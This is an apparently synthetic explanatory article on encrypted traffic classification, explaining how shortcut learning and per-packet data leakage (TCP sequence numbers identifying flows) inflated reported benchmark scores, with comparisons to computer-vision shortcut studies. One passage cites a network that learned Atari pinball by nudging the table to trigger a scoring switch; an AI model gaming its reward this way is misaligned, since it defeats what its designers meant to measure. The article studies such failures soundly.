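# Encrypted traffic classification as a case of shortcut learning and benchmark overclaiming

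## How encrypted traffic classifiers are built and scored

Encrypted traffic classification is the task of identifying what produced a stream of network data, for example an application, a website or a piece of malware, when encryption hides the content. The classifier is now usually a machine-learning model trained on recorded traffic of known origin. Between 2022 and 2024, several research groups published models that scored 95 to 99% on the usual test sets, but those scores fell under stricter testing.

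### A web visit as an observer sees it

When someone opens a web page, the data travel in packets. Each packet consists of headers, which the network needs for delivery, and a payload, which is the content being delivered. The headers contain the addresses of the two machines and a port number at each end, which tells the machine which program the packet is for. The source and destination addresses, source and destination ports, and protocol (usually TCP or UDP) make up the 5-tuple. All packets of one connection, in both directions, share these five values and form a flow. *SoK* (Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, however, uses "flow" for one direction only and "session" for the two-way exchange.

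The browser first opens a TCP connection. TCP numbers the bytes it carries so that the receiver can put them in order and confirm their arrival, and each side starts counting from a random value. *The Sweet Danger of Sugar* (Zhao, Dettori and colleagues, 2025) points out that all packets of a flow therefore carry sequence and acknowledgement numbers that are close together. Anyone on the path can read these numbers throughout the connection.

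TLS then encrypts the connection. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026), the current specification, gives the order of messages. The browser sends a ClientHello, which contains a random number, the protocol versions and ciphers it supports, and its half of a key exchange. The server replies with a ServerHello containing the other half. Both ends compute the same secret keys from the two halves, but an eavesdropper who saw both messages cannot. Everything TLS sends afterwards is encrypted, including the rest of the handshake (the server's certificate, a signature showing that the server holds the matching private key, and a final check by each side). The browser then requests the page and the server sends it.

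The browser sends the site's name before the encryption keys exist. A single server often hosts many sites at one address and needs the name to pick a certificate, so the browser puts it in a ClientHello field called the server name indication, or SNI. In an example from *The New Illustrated TLS Connection*, a byte-by-byte annotation of a connection, nineteen readable bytes spell out "example.ulfheim.net". The name stays readable unless the browser encrypts the ClientHello under a public key of the server, a remedy described in *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, 2026), which became a proposed standard in March 2026.

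An observer of an ordinary visit thus sees the addresses and ports, the TCP numbers, often the SNI, and the size, direction and arrival time of every packet, but not the certificate, the particular page, or anything the visitor reads or types. Encryption leaves the length of a message roughly unchanged, so packet sizes still reflect it. A draft of the TLS 1.3 specification from the internet standards body IETF (2024) states that the protocol does not hide length, though either end may pad its messages to obscure it. A video stream and a chat session look different to an observer even when both are encrypted.

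### Why operators want labels

Rezaei and Liu (2019), in *Deep Learning for Encrypted Traffic Classification*, list the usual purposes as service quality, capacity planning, billing, and the detection of malware and intrusions. These purposes have different requirements. To give a video call priority over a file download, a network has to recognise the call within its first few packets, while a billing system can wait until the flow has ended. Wickramasinghe and colleagues add lawful interception to the list. Blocking is another, cruder use, since the SNI alone is often enough for it. Bortzmeyer (2026), in *RFC 9849 : TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, mentions Russia as a place where the readable name is used for censorship.

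Operators first classified traffic by port number, until too many applications borrowed well-known ports or used unregistered ones. They then searched the payload for known patterns and keywords, which is called deep packet inspection, until encryption hid the payload. Some researchers turned to the parts of the handshake that were still in plain text. FlowPrint, for example, builds fingerprints partly from certificates. In tests reported in *ET-BERT* (Lin, Xiong and colleagues, 2022), it scored 87% on a collection of Android app traffic and 11% on a collection of TLS 1.3 traffic. TLS 1.3 encrypts certificates, so FlowPrint can't use them there, though the two collections also differ in other ways. Sizes, timings and some header values remained visible, but rules for these are hard to write by hand, so the field turned to machine learning models that find the rules themselves.

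### What the model receives

Published classifiers work from three kinds of input, sometimes mixed.

Flow statistics summarize a whole connection in a short list of numbers, such as its duration, the bytes and packets sent each way, and the average packet size. *CESNET-QUIC22* (Luxemburk, Hynek and colleagues, 2023) also includes histograms that count the packets in each of eight size ranges and the gaps between packets in each of eight time ranges. A simple model such as a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, can work directly on such a list. However, the numbers aren't very informative until most of the flow has passed, which delays classification.

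Packet sequences preserve the order of packets, which is lost in summary statistics. For each of the first packets in a flow, the model receives the size, the direction and the time since the previous packet. A sequence might begin with 500 bytes sent, 1,400 received 20 milliseconds later, another 1,400 received immediately after, and then 90 sent. Luxemburk and colleagues store up to 30 packets per flow this way, and Rezaei and Liu report that in many studies the first 20 or fewer were enough for reasonable accuracy. The timings can help identify a service because they partly reflect how long its server takes to prepare an answer, but they also vary with the distance between the two machines and how busy the network is.

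A designer who uses raw bytes makes no such selection. The model receives the packet, headers and ciphertext alike, as a row of numbers from 0 to 255, and training determines which positions matter. Designers usually do remove the most obvious identifiers. To stop the model from memorising which address belongs to which application, for example, Lin and colleagues removed the Ethernet header, the IP header with its addresses, and the port numbers, but they left in the TCP sequence numbers.

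### Pre-training on raw bytes

Labelled traffic is hard to collect because somebody has to record it under conditions where its source is certain, whereas unlabelled traffic takes almost no effort to collect. Training on large amounts of unlabelled text had worked well for language models, and from 2020 onwards researchers applied the same approach to packets.

Training has two stages. In the first, designers hide part of the input and train a network to predict it, which needs no labels because the hidden part is the right answer. They keep the network's encoder, which turns each packet or flow into a list of numbers called an embedding. If this training goes well, inputs that are alike in some important way have similar embeddings. In the second stage, the designers attach a small classifier, called the head, to the encoder and train on labelled examples.

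Researchers can then either freeze the encoder, so that only the head learns, or leave it unfrozen, so that training on labelled data can change the encoder too. Unfreezing usually raises the score but makes it harder to interpret, because with enough labelled data the encoder can discard what it learned in the first stage and learn the task from scratch. Zhao, Dettori and colleagues found that earlier traffic classifiers of this type had all used unfrozen encoders.

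ET-BERT, by Lin and colleagues, follows the training method of language models most closely. It treats each pair of neighbouring bytes as a word, which gives a vocabulary of at most 65,536. Pre-training on about 30 gigabytes of data teaches the model to predict a random 15% of these words from the others. It also teaches the model to classify whether two pieces of traffic came from the same burst, a run of packets going one way. After fine-tuning, ET-BERT reached an F1 score of 98.9% on a task of recognising services inside and outside a VPN, and 97.4% on a task with 120 classes of TLS 1.3 traffic, ten points above the best earlier method.

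*Yet Another Traffic Classifier* (Zhao, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) argues that traffic bytes are more like pixels than words, because a single byte has no meaning by itself. Its model, YaTC, arranges the first part of each of five packets in a square of 40 by 40 bytes. Each packet gets two rows for its headers and six for its payload, so a long payload cannot take space from the headers or the other packets. In pre-training, 90% of the square is hidden and the network learns to reconstruct it. YaTC reached 98.07% accuracy on ISCXVPN2016, a collection of VPN traffic, and 97.86% on USTC-TFC2016, a collection that includes malware.

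Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *NetMamba*, still used 80 header bytes and 240 payload bytes for each of five packets, but put them in a single line, arguing that stacking rows places unrelated bytes next to each other. They also replaced the Transformer, the architecture behind both earlier models, with Mamba, whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the input rather than its square. NetMamba ran up to 60 times faster than competing models and scored 98.05% and 99.60% on the same two collections.

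*NetMamba+* (2026) continues this line of work with a model that combines several kinds of input and a system that classifies live traffic. *Universal Embedding Function for Traffic Classification via QUIC Domain Recognition Pretraining* (2025) describes an encoder pre-trained on packet sequences, rather than raw bytes, to recognise the domain name in the SNI.

### The datasets

Four collections of traffic recur throughout this literature.

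- ISCXVPN2016 holds recordings of six types of service, among them chat, email, video streaming and internet calls, made both with and without a VPN.
- USTC-TFC2016 holds traffic from ten ordinary applications and ten pieces of malware.
- CSTNET-TLS1.3, which Lin and colleagues gathered on a Chinese research network between March and July 2021 and labelled by SNI, covers 120 websites; the task of telling them apart goes by the name TLS-120.
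- CESNET-QUIC22 holds 153 million flows that Luxemburk and colleagues recorded over four weeks in late 2022 on the Czech national research network, sorted by SNI into 102 services. The flows use QUIC, a newer protocol that runs over UDP and may come to replace TLS over TCP. The collection offers packet sequences and flow statistics, with no raw payloads.

Two scores on the same dataset are not necessarily comparable. Lin and colleagues reported 98.90% accuracy for ET-BERT on their service task from ISCXVPN2016. The YaTC paper reported 87.74% for ET-BERT on its version of the dataset, and the NetMamba paper reported 95.66%. According to Zhao, Dettori and colleagues, such gaps can arise because each team cleans and samples the recordings differently, and often even the number of classes differs.

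### Splits

A model can memorise the examples it learns from, so designers hold some data back from training. They train the model on the training set, use a validation set to choose between versions of it, and calculate the published score on the test set. A common split is 8:1:1. The test set is supposed to represent new traffic, and how well it does so depends on the unit by which designers split the data.

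A per-packet split assigns each packet at random to the training, validation or test set. With an 80/10/10 ratio, a flow of 40 packets will have about 32 in the training set, four in the validation set and four in the test set. A per-flow split puts all 40 in the same set. Stricter splits keep all traffic from a recording session (session-disjoint) or a server address (server-disjoint) in one set. A split by time, also stricter, uses earlier traffic for training and later traffic for testing, as an operator would have to. *When Simple Model Just Works* (2025) splits CESNET-QUIC22 by time, using the first week for training and the other three for testing.

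### Accuracy and macro-F1

Accuracy is the share of test cases that the model labels correctly. It is easy to grasp and, when some classes are much larger than others, easy to do well on. Imagine 1,000 flows, of which 950 are benign and 50 come from malware, and a classifier that produces these results:

| True class | Labelled benign | Labelled malware | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
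| Benign (950 flows) | 940 | 10 | 95.9% | 98.9% | 97.4% |
| Malware (50 flows) | 40 | 10 | 50.0% | 20.0% | 28.6% |

Suppose a classifier labels 950 of 1,000 flows correctly, an accuracy of 95%, but finds only 10 of the 50 malware flows. Precision and recall measure such errors for each class. Precision is the share of flows labelled as a class that belong to it. The classifier labels 20 flows as malware and 10 of them are, so its precision for malware is 50%. Recall is the share of a class's flows that the classifier finds, here 10 of 50, or 20%. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either one is low. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores over all classes, with each class counted equally whatever its size, and here it is 63%.

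A program that called every flow benign would also have an accuracy of 95%. Its macro-F1 would be 49%.

Lin and colleagues found a gap of this size on traffic from the anonymity network Tor, where FlowPrint had an accuracy of 91% but a macro-F1 of 37%. Some papers report weighted F1, in which each class counts in proportion to its size. The classifier in the table has a weighted F1 of 94%, which reflects the missed malware little more than accuracy does. ET-BERT's published F1 scores are macro averages, while NetMamba's are weighted.

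## What shortcut learning means, and how it appears in computer vision

A high test score shows that a model has found some rule that works on the test set, but it doesn't show which rule. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions, such as real use. Zhao, Dettori and colleagues later adopted this definition for encrypted traffic.

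Geirhos and colleagues illustrate shortcut learning with a small neural network that learns to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers move the shapes elsewhere, its accuracy falls to chance because it learned to classify them by position.

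At least two other rules would have fitted the same pictures: shape, which a person would use, and the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars. The training data does not specify which rule the designers wanted, and training favours whichever is easiest to learn, which depends partly on the network's design. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in the image, could not have used position in this way.

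### The definition as a condition

Geirhos and colleagues sort features by the data on which they work. Overfitting features give the right answer only on the training data. Shortcut features also work on test data drawn from the same distribution as the training data, and intended features keep working when conditions change.

| What the model relies on | Training data | Benchmark's test data | Changed conditions |
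|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting features | works | fails | fails |
| Shortcut features | works | works | fails |
| Intended features | works | works | works |

For a shortcut to cause trouble, two things have to be true. The data must contain a feature whose link with the label is the same in training and test data but different in deployment, and the model must rely on that feature. The part about the data can be written as:

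P_train(label | feature) = P_test(label | feature) ≠ P_deployment(label | feature)

Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of cows and camels, with 95% of the cows on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. The rule "grass means cow" scores 95% in training and 95% in testing. At a zoo where half the animals of each kind stand on grass, it scores 50%. A model that uses body shape and is right 90% of the time in both settings would score five points lower than the shortcut on the benchmark but 40 points higher at the zoo, so choosing by benchmark score would select the model that does worse at the zoo.

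*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) formalizes shortcut learning for robots that act on camera images and an instruction in words. In the training data, an irrelevant visual cue Z carries information about the task T, written I_train(T; Z) > 0. A robot can therefore guess the task from the cue and ignore the instruction. Ordinary tests can't expose this because they keep the same pairings of task and cue. Out-of-distribution tests pair the cue for one task with the instruction for another.

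### Overfitting, label errors and distribution shift

Ordinary overfitting is the easiest to detect of the faults related to shortcut learning. A model that has memorised its training examples does badly on held-out ones, so comparing the two scores reveals the problem. This comparison doesn't reveal a shortcut, because the held-out examples contain it too.

A label error is an incorrect label, such as "horse" on a picture of a donkey. Shortcuts can exist without label errors. In the cow and camel benchmark, the grass would be just as misleading if every picture were labeled correctly, so rechecking the labels would not help.

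Distribution shift is any difference between the training data and the data a model meets later. A shift can expose a shortcut, but it can also hurt a model that has none. For example, fog makes a cow harder to recognise by its shape. Lower accuracy on new data is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut, and errors that follow the cue are much better evidence. *When Listening Becomes Easier* counts how often a robot attempts the task that matches the cue instead of the one in the instruction, separately from its other failures. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) similarly uses pictures of an object from one class overlaid with a texture from another. It gives more weight to accuracy on these conflicting pictures than to ordinary accuracy, because an ordinary test set can preserve the misleading link between cue and class.

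### Animals, a source tag and the origin of pictures

Wildlife cameras make a good test of reliance on backgrounds, because each camera stays in one place and photographs the same scene. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used 57,868 pictures from 20 such cameras in the American Southwest. They trained a classifier to recognise 15 kinds of animal in pictures from ten sites, then tested it on pictures taken at those sites on other days and on pictures from nine new sites. Its error rate was 19% at the training sites and 41% at the new ones. The overall mix of species was similar in both tests, but it varied from site to site, so the background gave some information about which animal was likely.

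When Beery and colleagues cropped the pictures to the animals, the error rates fell to 8% at familiar sites and 20% at new ones. Cropping helped a lot, but the error rate was still more than twice as high at new sites, so the background can't be the whole explanation. Lighting, camera type and viewing angle also vary from site to site. The researchers didn't test the shortcut directly by moving animals from one background to another. Their results show more firmly that testing at familiar sites greatly understated the error at new ones. Using four times as many training pictures from the same sites improved accuracy at new sites by less than three percentage points.

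*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) directly tested what image classifiers rely on. The title refers to a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reading its questioners' faces (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024). The study compared a neural network with an older classifier based on Fisher vectors, using PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. Both did very well at recognising horses. The researchers divided each classifier's output score among the pixels to produce a heat map of what the decision rested on. The network's map highlighted the horse and rider, while the older classifier's map highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source.

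Removing the tag greatly lowered the older classifier's score for "horse" but hardly changed the network's. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older classifier's prediction changed from "car" to "horse". This is stronger evidence than the wildlife study's, because only the tag changed.

The neural network also used a shortcut. It accepted only square pictures, so the software added padding to the edges of the others, and in aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue. The network used this padding as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers missed the shortcut when they inspected heat maps by hand, and found it only with a program that grouped the maps by similarity.

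Image datasets also have recognisable biases. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, trained a simple classifier to name which of 12 datasets a picture came from. It was right 39% of the time, where guessing would give 8%. Subject matter explains some of this, since some datasets were weighted towards city streets and others towards single objects. But on cropped pictures of cars from five datasets, the classifier was still right 61% of the time, against 20% for guessing. One dataset had more side views, for example, and another had more racing cars. Because of these biases, car classifiers performed worse on other datasets. Their average precision, a measure that combines precision and recall, averaged 53.4% on the dataset they were trained on and 27.5% on the others.

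Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game of naming the dataset a picture came from, using three much larger and more varied collections from the web. A modern network named the right collection for 84.7% of new pictures, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse the training pictures for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%. The network still scored 68.4% when every picture was shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, so its advantage did not come mainly from traces of file compression or similar technical marks.

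Liu and He also ran a control to separate memorising from finding a real pattern. They drew three sets at random from a single collection, so that no pattern could distinguish them. With few pictures, the network memorised which set each one belonged to and scored 100% in training, but about 33% on new pictures. With 100,000 pictures per set, it couldn't learn the training data. On the three real collections, more training pictures made it better on new ones. The features it found there were real properties of the collections, and they would become shortcuts in a benchmark that took its horses from one collection and its cars from another.

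### Whether current models still do it

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, still take shortcuts even though they train on far more varied data than the classifiers above. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) starts from questions about real pictures that GPT-4o got wrong, and keeps those where people and further tests traced the mistake to a misleading association. The benchmark has 1,364 multiple-choice questions covering 124 kinds of association. The best of 15 models scored 37.1%. Low scores were expected because the questions began as one model's mistakes, and the scores don't measure how often such mistakes happen in ordinary use. Additional training on artificial examples raised performance to 78.4%, including on kinds of association that the training had not covered.

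The associations partly reflect which things appear together in the training data. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) studies CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions and now used as the visual part of many larger systems. CLIP was more accurate on combinations of things that often occurred together in its training data, and systems built on it showed the same pattern. *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (2026) cites earlier evidence of background bias in large vision-language models and concludes that scale alone does not remove it.

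Some models can answer many visual benchmark questions without seeing the images. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, gave four leading models of late 2025 the questions from six visual benchmarks without the images. The models kept 70 to 80% of their usual accuracy on average, often while describing details of images they had never received. Some of that accuracy comes from lucky guesses, which the figure does not correct for. But *Mirage* also reports that a small text-only model, trained on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, beat both the leading models and radiologists on the held-out questions. A high score on that benchmark therefore does not require looking at an X-ray. The result does not prove that the larger models ignore an image when they have one.

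Other shortcuts are in the picture but invisible to people. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) studied the faint traces that cameras and image software leave in pixels. These traces correlate with subject matter. In one large web collection, for example, football pictures tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land. To test how such correlations affect a network, the researchers took ImageNet, a standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, and tied each class to one of 22 JPEG compression settings. They varied how reliably the setting matched the class and trained a network on each version.

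As the link between compression and class grew stronger, accuracy rose on test pictures that had the same link and fell on the original test pictures. The experiment had deliberately produced a shortcut, and a researcher who tested only on the pictures with the link would have reported an improvement. Weak links caused no noticeable loss of accuracy, and the natural link in ImageNet is weak. The experiment therefore shows that networks will use invisible traces of compression, but not that ordinary ImageNet scores depend much on them.

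### Rebuilding the ImageNet test set

Researchers had tuned their models against the same ImageNet test pictures for years, which raised the suspicion that some of the progress on the benchmark wasn't real. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by making a new test set of 10,000 pictures. They took pictures from the same website and a similar period, and had crowd workers check them in the same way as before. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model went from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much older one, from 56.5% to 44.0%.

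The models' ranking hardly changed, however, and each point gained on the old test set corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. If years of tuning had caused the drop, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy. Recht and colleagues concluded that overfitting to the test set was an unlikely explanation and that the new pictures were slightly harder to classify.

"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" traces much of the difficulty of its new test images to how they were checked. Workers saw a grid of pictures and selected those that showed a given object. The share of workers who selected a picture predicted how easily models recognised it, and the main new test set was meant to match the original on this share. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the matched version and 2.1 points higher on a version made from the pictures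 that workers selected most often, although all the pictures in both versions had correct labels.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, then found a flaw in the matching. Because only about ten workers had judged each picture, some unclear pictures got a high share by chance. The new candidates came from a pool with more unclear pictures than the old test set, so more of these were included. When Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each picture, the average share was 85.2% for the old pictures and 80.7% for the new. After they corrected for this, about 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained.

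ImageNet was thus more reliable for ranking models than for predicting how often they would be right on other photographs. But the replication could not rule out shortcuts, because Recht and colleagues followed the original procedure as closely as they could. Cows would mostly stand on grass in the new pictures, as they did in the old ones, so a model that relied on the grass would keep its place in the ranking. New traffic recordings made in the same laboratory with the same equipment would have the same limitation.

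### How pictures differ from packets

Shortcuts are harder to notice in encrypted traffic than in images. A person can see the grass behind a cow, but a TCP sequence number looks like any other number and identifies a flow only because it is close to the numbers in the flow's other packets. People also know roughly how they recognise a cow, so relying on grass seems wrong to them. Nobody recognises applications by reading encrypted packets, so people have no similar sense of how a traffic classifier should work.

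Shortcuts in images can also be hard to notice, so this difference is easy to overstate. The tag on the horse pictures was visible, but it went unnoticed because people rarely look through thousands of pictures one by one. The compression traces that Stojnić and colleagues studied are as invisible to the eye as anything in a packet header.

A suspected cue is easier to test in packets than in images, because protocol specifications give the position and meaning of every header field. A researcher can replace one field with random values, leave every other byte unchanged, and retrain the model. Zhao, Dettori and colleagues randomised the IP addresses and the time-to-live value (a counter that limits how many routers a packet can pass through) when they pre-trained their own model, so that it could not memorise them.

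Pictures have no such list of fields, and a background has no exact edge. When Beery and colleagues cropped the background away, differences in lighting and camera remained. Stojnić and colleagues found that blurring pictures during training made their networks less sensitive to compression and other processing, but did little to make them less sensitive to traces of the camera. Combining blurring, colour changes and conversion to grey worked much better against both, but it alters the whole picture. *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (2026) masks the parts of a robot's view that do not matter for its task, which requires a way to decide which parts those are.

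Masking a field exactly does not always remove the information in it. Geirhos and colleagues mention a hiring tool at Amazon that favoured men. Removing applicants' names did not help, because the tool could infer gender from other details, such as the name of a women's college. A traffic researcher who blanks one header field likewise has to check whether another reveals the same information. Packet sizes and timings are also a problem because they may contain both misleading cues and the evidence the classifier needs.

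### Is a shortcut just a feature someone dislikes?

Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the intended solution is "clearly in the eye of the beholder". In their own example, nothing about the pictures makes shape a better answer than position. A sceptic could go further and say that the model found a pattern that predicts the label, as its designers asked, and that "shortcut" only expresses their disappointment.

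Under the condition given earlier, calling a feature a shortcut means predicting that its link to the label will fail where the model is used, rather than expressing a dislike of the feature. Someone must choose and state where the model will be used, but whether the link holds there is a question of fact. Suppose a park wants to label pictures from ten cameras that will never move. A classifier that uses the scenery may work well as long as each site keeps its usual animals, and calling the scenery a shortcut would then be a mistake. If the park plans to install cameras at new sites, the same classifier has a fault, and a test at new sites can measure how large it is.

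Lapuschkin and colleagues describe a similar case in which a network learned to play Atari pinball. It nudged the table so that the ball crossed a scoring switch again and again, without needing the flippers. This strategy works very well in the game, but a few strong nudges would end the turn on a real machine.

A feature can also be a nuisance for one purpose and useful for another. Stojnić and colleagues found that sensitivity to camera and compression traces, which can mislead a network about what a picture shows, partly explains why some networks detect AI-generated images well. In traffic classification, the server's address may reliably identify a service for an operator who will see the same servers next week, but fail for one who needs to recognise that service on servers it has not used before.

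## The same connection in training and test data

Many of the near-perfect scores in encrypted traffic classification depended on a mistake by researchers as well as on shortcuts the models learned. The researchers let packets from the same connection into both the training and the test data, a kind of mistake called leakage.

### What counts as leakage

Leakage means that training or evaluation contains information that would not be available in real use. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) defines it more formally as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and the outcome it predicts that arises from how researchers collect, sample or process the data. This relationship is missing from the data that the scientific claim is about, so leakage usually inflates the test score. The paper distinguishes eight types of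 leakage in three groups.

- Training and test data are not cleanly separate. Researchers may have no test set at all, process the two sets together (for example, to fill in missing values), use both to choose features, or leave duplicates of the same example in both.
- The model uses a feature it should not have. One study predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for high blood pressure.
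- The test data differ from the data the claim is about. They may be older than the training data, depend on the training data, or come from a biased sample.

When packets from the same flow are in both the training and test sets, the test data depend on the training data. Kapoor and Narayanan illustrate this dependence with a study that predicted gene mutations from tissue images and had images of the same patient in both sets. The study made a claim about new patients but tested the model on patients whose images it had trained on.

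They allow an exception where the claim itself concerns data with the same dependence. This exception is a poor defence of the per-packet split. An operator who has identified a connection from its first packets will meet more packets from it, but can label them all without a model by looking up their 5-tuple in a list.

The fault is common. Kapoor and Narayanan found 22 reviews, from 17 fields, that together had reported leakage in 294 papers. They regard this as a lower bound, partly because most of the reviews checked only the papers' text, not their code. The project's running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. The four papers it lists under computer networks all have dependent training and test samples.

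### Leakage without a shortcut, and a shortcut without leakage

Leakage is a fault in the evaluation, whereas a shortcut is a rule the model has learned. Either can occur without the other, but they often occur together, as when a per-packet split lets a model recognise flows from its training data.

Suppose a researcher has 500 possible features of packet sizes and keeps the 20 that work best on the whole dataset, including the test data. This is leakage, and it makes the score somewhat too high. The 20 features may still be sound, in which case the model has no shortcut and will keep working, only a little less well than reported.

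The benchmark of cows on grass and camels on sand has the opposite problem. Even if every photograph is different and shows a different animal, so that nothing leaks from the training data into the test data, the model still learns to identify cows by the grass. An operator who trained a model on January's traffic and tested it on February's would avoid both problems if the model recognised internet calls by the steady stream of small packets that a call needs on any network.

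Kapoor and Narayanan draw the boundary less sharply, because they also count a biased test sample as leakage. If the claim were about cows everywhere, they would count a test set of cows on grass as leakage. The narrower usage has a practical advantage because the two faults need different remedies, and splitting the data properly would not add any images of cows on sand.

### How a sequence number gives away a flow

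Each side of a TCP connection counts its bytes from a random starting value between zero and about 4.3 billion. A packet's sequence number gives the sender's position in its own data, and its acknowledgement number gives the position up to which the sender has received the other side's data. In packets going the other way, the two counters swap fields.

A flow of 100 packets with 1,400 bytes each moves these counters by 140,000 steps, about 0.003% of their range. The flow's values therefore all fall within a tiny part of each counter's range, and those of other flows almost certainly fall elsewhere. In *The Sweet Danger of Sugar*, Zhao and colleagues call such values implicit flow identifiers because they single out a connection without naming it. The sequence and acknowledgement numbers together provide about 64 random bits, far more than needed to tell apart the flows in a dataset. The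 optional TCP timestamp is also an implicit identifier, because packets sent close together have similar timestamps.

None of this depends on which website the flow came from. The starting points are random, and the same browser will get new ones when it visits the same page a minute later, so a model that associates a range of sequence numbers with a site has learned a property of one recording.

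### A worked example

A dataset of 120 websites with 10 flows per site and 100 packets per flow would contain 120,000 packets. A random 8:1:1 per-packet split would put 96,000 in the training set and 12,000 each in the validation and test sets.

Any test packet has 99 siblings, meaning other packets from its flow. Each has an 80% chance of being in the training set, so on average 79 of them are. If we treat the assignments as independent, the chance that none of them is there is

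0.2^99 ≈ 6 × 10^−70

Short flows leak almost as badly. For a test packet from a five-packet flow, the chance that none of the other four packets is in the training set is 0.2^4, or 0.16%.

A lookup table would score close to 100% on a task with 120 classes, even though it contains no information about what any site's traffic looks like. For every training packet, it would store the sequence number, the acknowledgement number and the site. Given a test packet, it would find the stored pair of numbers closest to the packet's own and return that pair's site. The chance that any two of the 1,200 flows overlap in both numbers is well under 1%, so the closest pair would nearly always come from the same flow as the test packet.

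A per-flow split puts eight flows from each site in the training set, one in the validation set and one in the test set, so no test packet comes from the same flow as a training packet. The table still returns an answer, but the closest pair now belongs to an arbitrary flow, so the answer is right about once in 120 times, or 0.8%.

If shared flows are the cause, the gap between the two splits should depend on how many packets each flow contributes. *Shortcut in Generalization* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) varied that number. With one packet per flow, the two splits gave nearly the same accuracy. The gap widened as more packets were kept, and with all packets it reached 17.8 percentage points on ISCXVPN2016 and 4.3 on USTC-TFC2016.

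Yu and colleagues also trained classifiers on one header field at a time. On ISCXVPN2016, the macro-F1 of a classifier trained on only the acknowledgement number was 28 points lower under a per-flow split than under a per-packet split. For the sequence number, the difference was 22 points. But when they removed either field from the full set and retrained the classifier, macro-F1 changed by at most 0.2 points. Other fields, such as the ports, probably identify the flow just as well, so deleting one identifier does little to prevent this kind of leakage.

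### What Zhao and colleagues tested

The lookup table is an extreme case. To find out how much published models benefited from the same leak, Zhao and colleagues ran a common set of tests on five: ET-BERT, TrafficFormer (a successor to ET-BERT), YaTC, NetMamba and netFound, which reads header fields, timings and only the first 12 bytes of each payload. They also tested four simple models and their own pre-trained model, Pcap-Encoder.

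The six tasks came from three datasets. On ISCXVPN2016, the models had to determine whether traffic used a VPN, which of six services it belonged to, and which of 16 applications produced it. On USTC-TFC2016, they had to distinguish malware from ordinary programs and identify which of 20 programs produced the traffic. On TLS-120, they had to identify the website. The public version of TLS-120 lacks the TCP handshake and the ClientHello, so the models could not get the site's name from the SNI.

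Zhao and colleagues first removed traffic unrelated to the labels, such as the messages devices send to find each other on the local network. This was about 5% of packets in ISCXVPN2016 and 10% in USTC-TFC2016. They then split the data by flow, 7:1, into training and test sets. In the training set, they cut every class down to the size of the smallest, which left 822 packets per site for TLS-120. They left the test classes in their natural proportions. For comparison, they ran the two hardest tasks with the random 8:1:1 per-packet split from the original ET-BERT work.

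In most of the tests, the models had to label a single packet. Some of the models are designed to take a whole flow as input, so the researchers gave these models the same packet repeated, five times in most cases and 72 times for netFound. This input is poorly suited to a model that relies on differences between packets.

### Results on single packets

On TLS-120, the models' accuracy was as follows.

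| Model | Per-packet, unfrozen | Per-packet, frozen | Per-flow, unfrozen | Per-flow, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ET-BERT | 97.4% | 17.5% | 28.0% | 10.9% |
| YaTC | 98.2% | 26.8% | 36.6% | 15.5% |
| NetMamba | 97.4% | 13.5% | 40.7% | 8.8% |
| TrafficFormer | 86.0% | 53.3% | 43.7% | 29.7% |
| netFound | 71.0% | 10.8% | 39.9% | 1.9% |
| Pcap-Encoder | 88.6% | 85.7% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

ET-BERT scored 97.4% under the per-packet split, 28.0% under the per-flow split, and 10.9% under the per-flow split with its encoder frozen. Random guessing would score 0.8%, so the models had learned something about the sites, but far less than a reader would infer from the per-packet scores.

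Scores did not collapse on every task. On the 16 applications of ISCXVPN2016, unfrozen ET-BERT fell only from 96.8% to 82.8%. All the models scored above 97% at separating malware from ordinary traffic, even with frozen encoders and a per-flow split. Zhao and colleagues considered that task too easy to be informative and left it out of the later tests.

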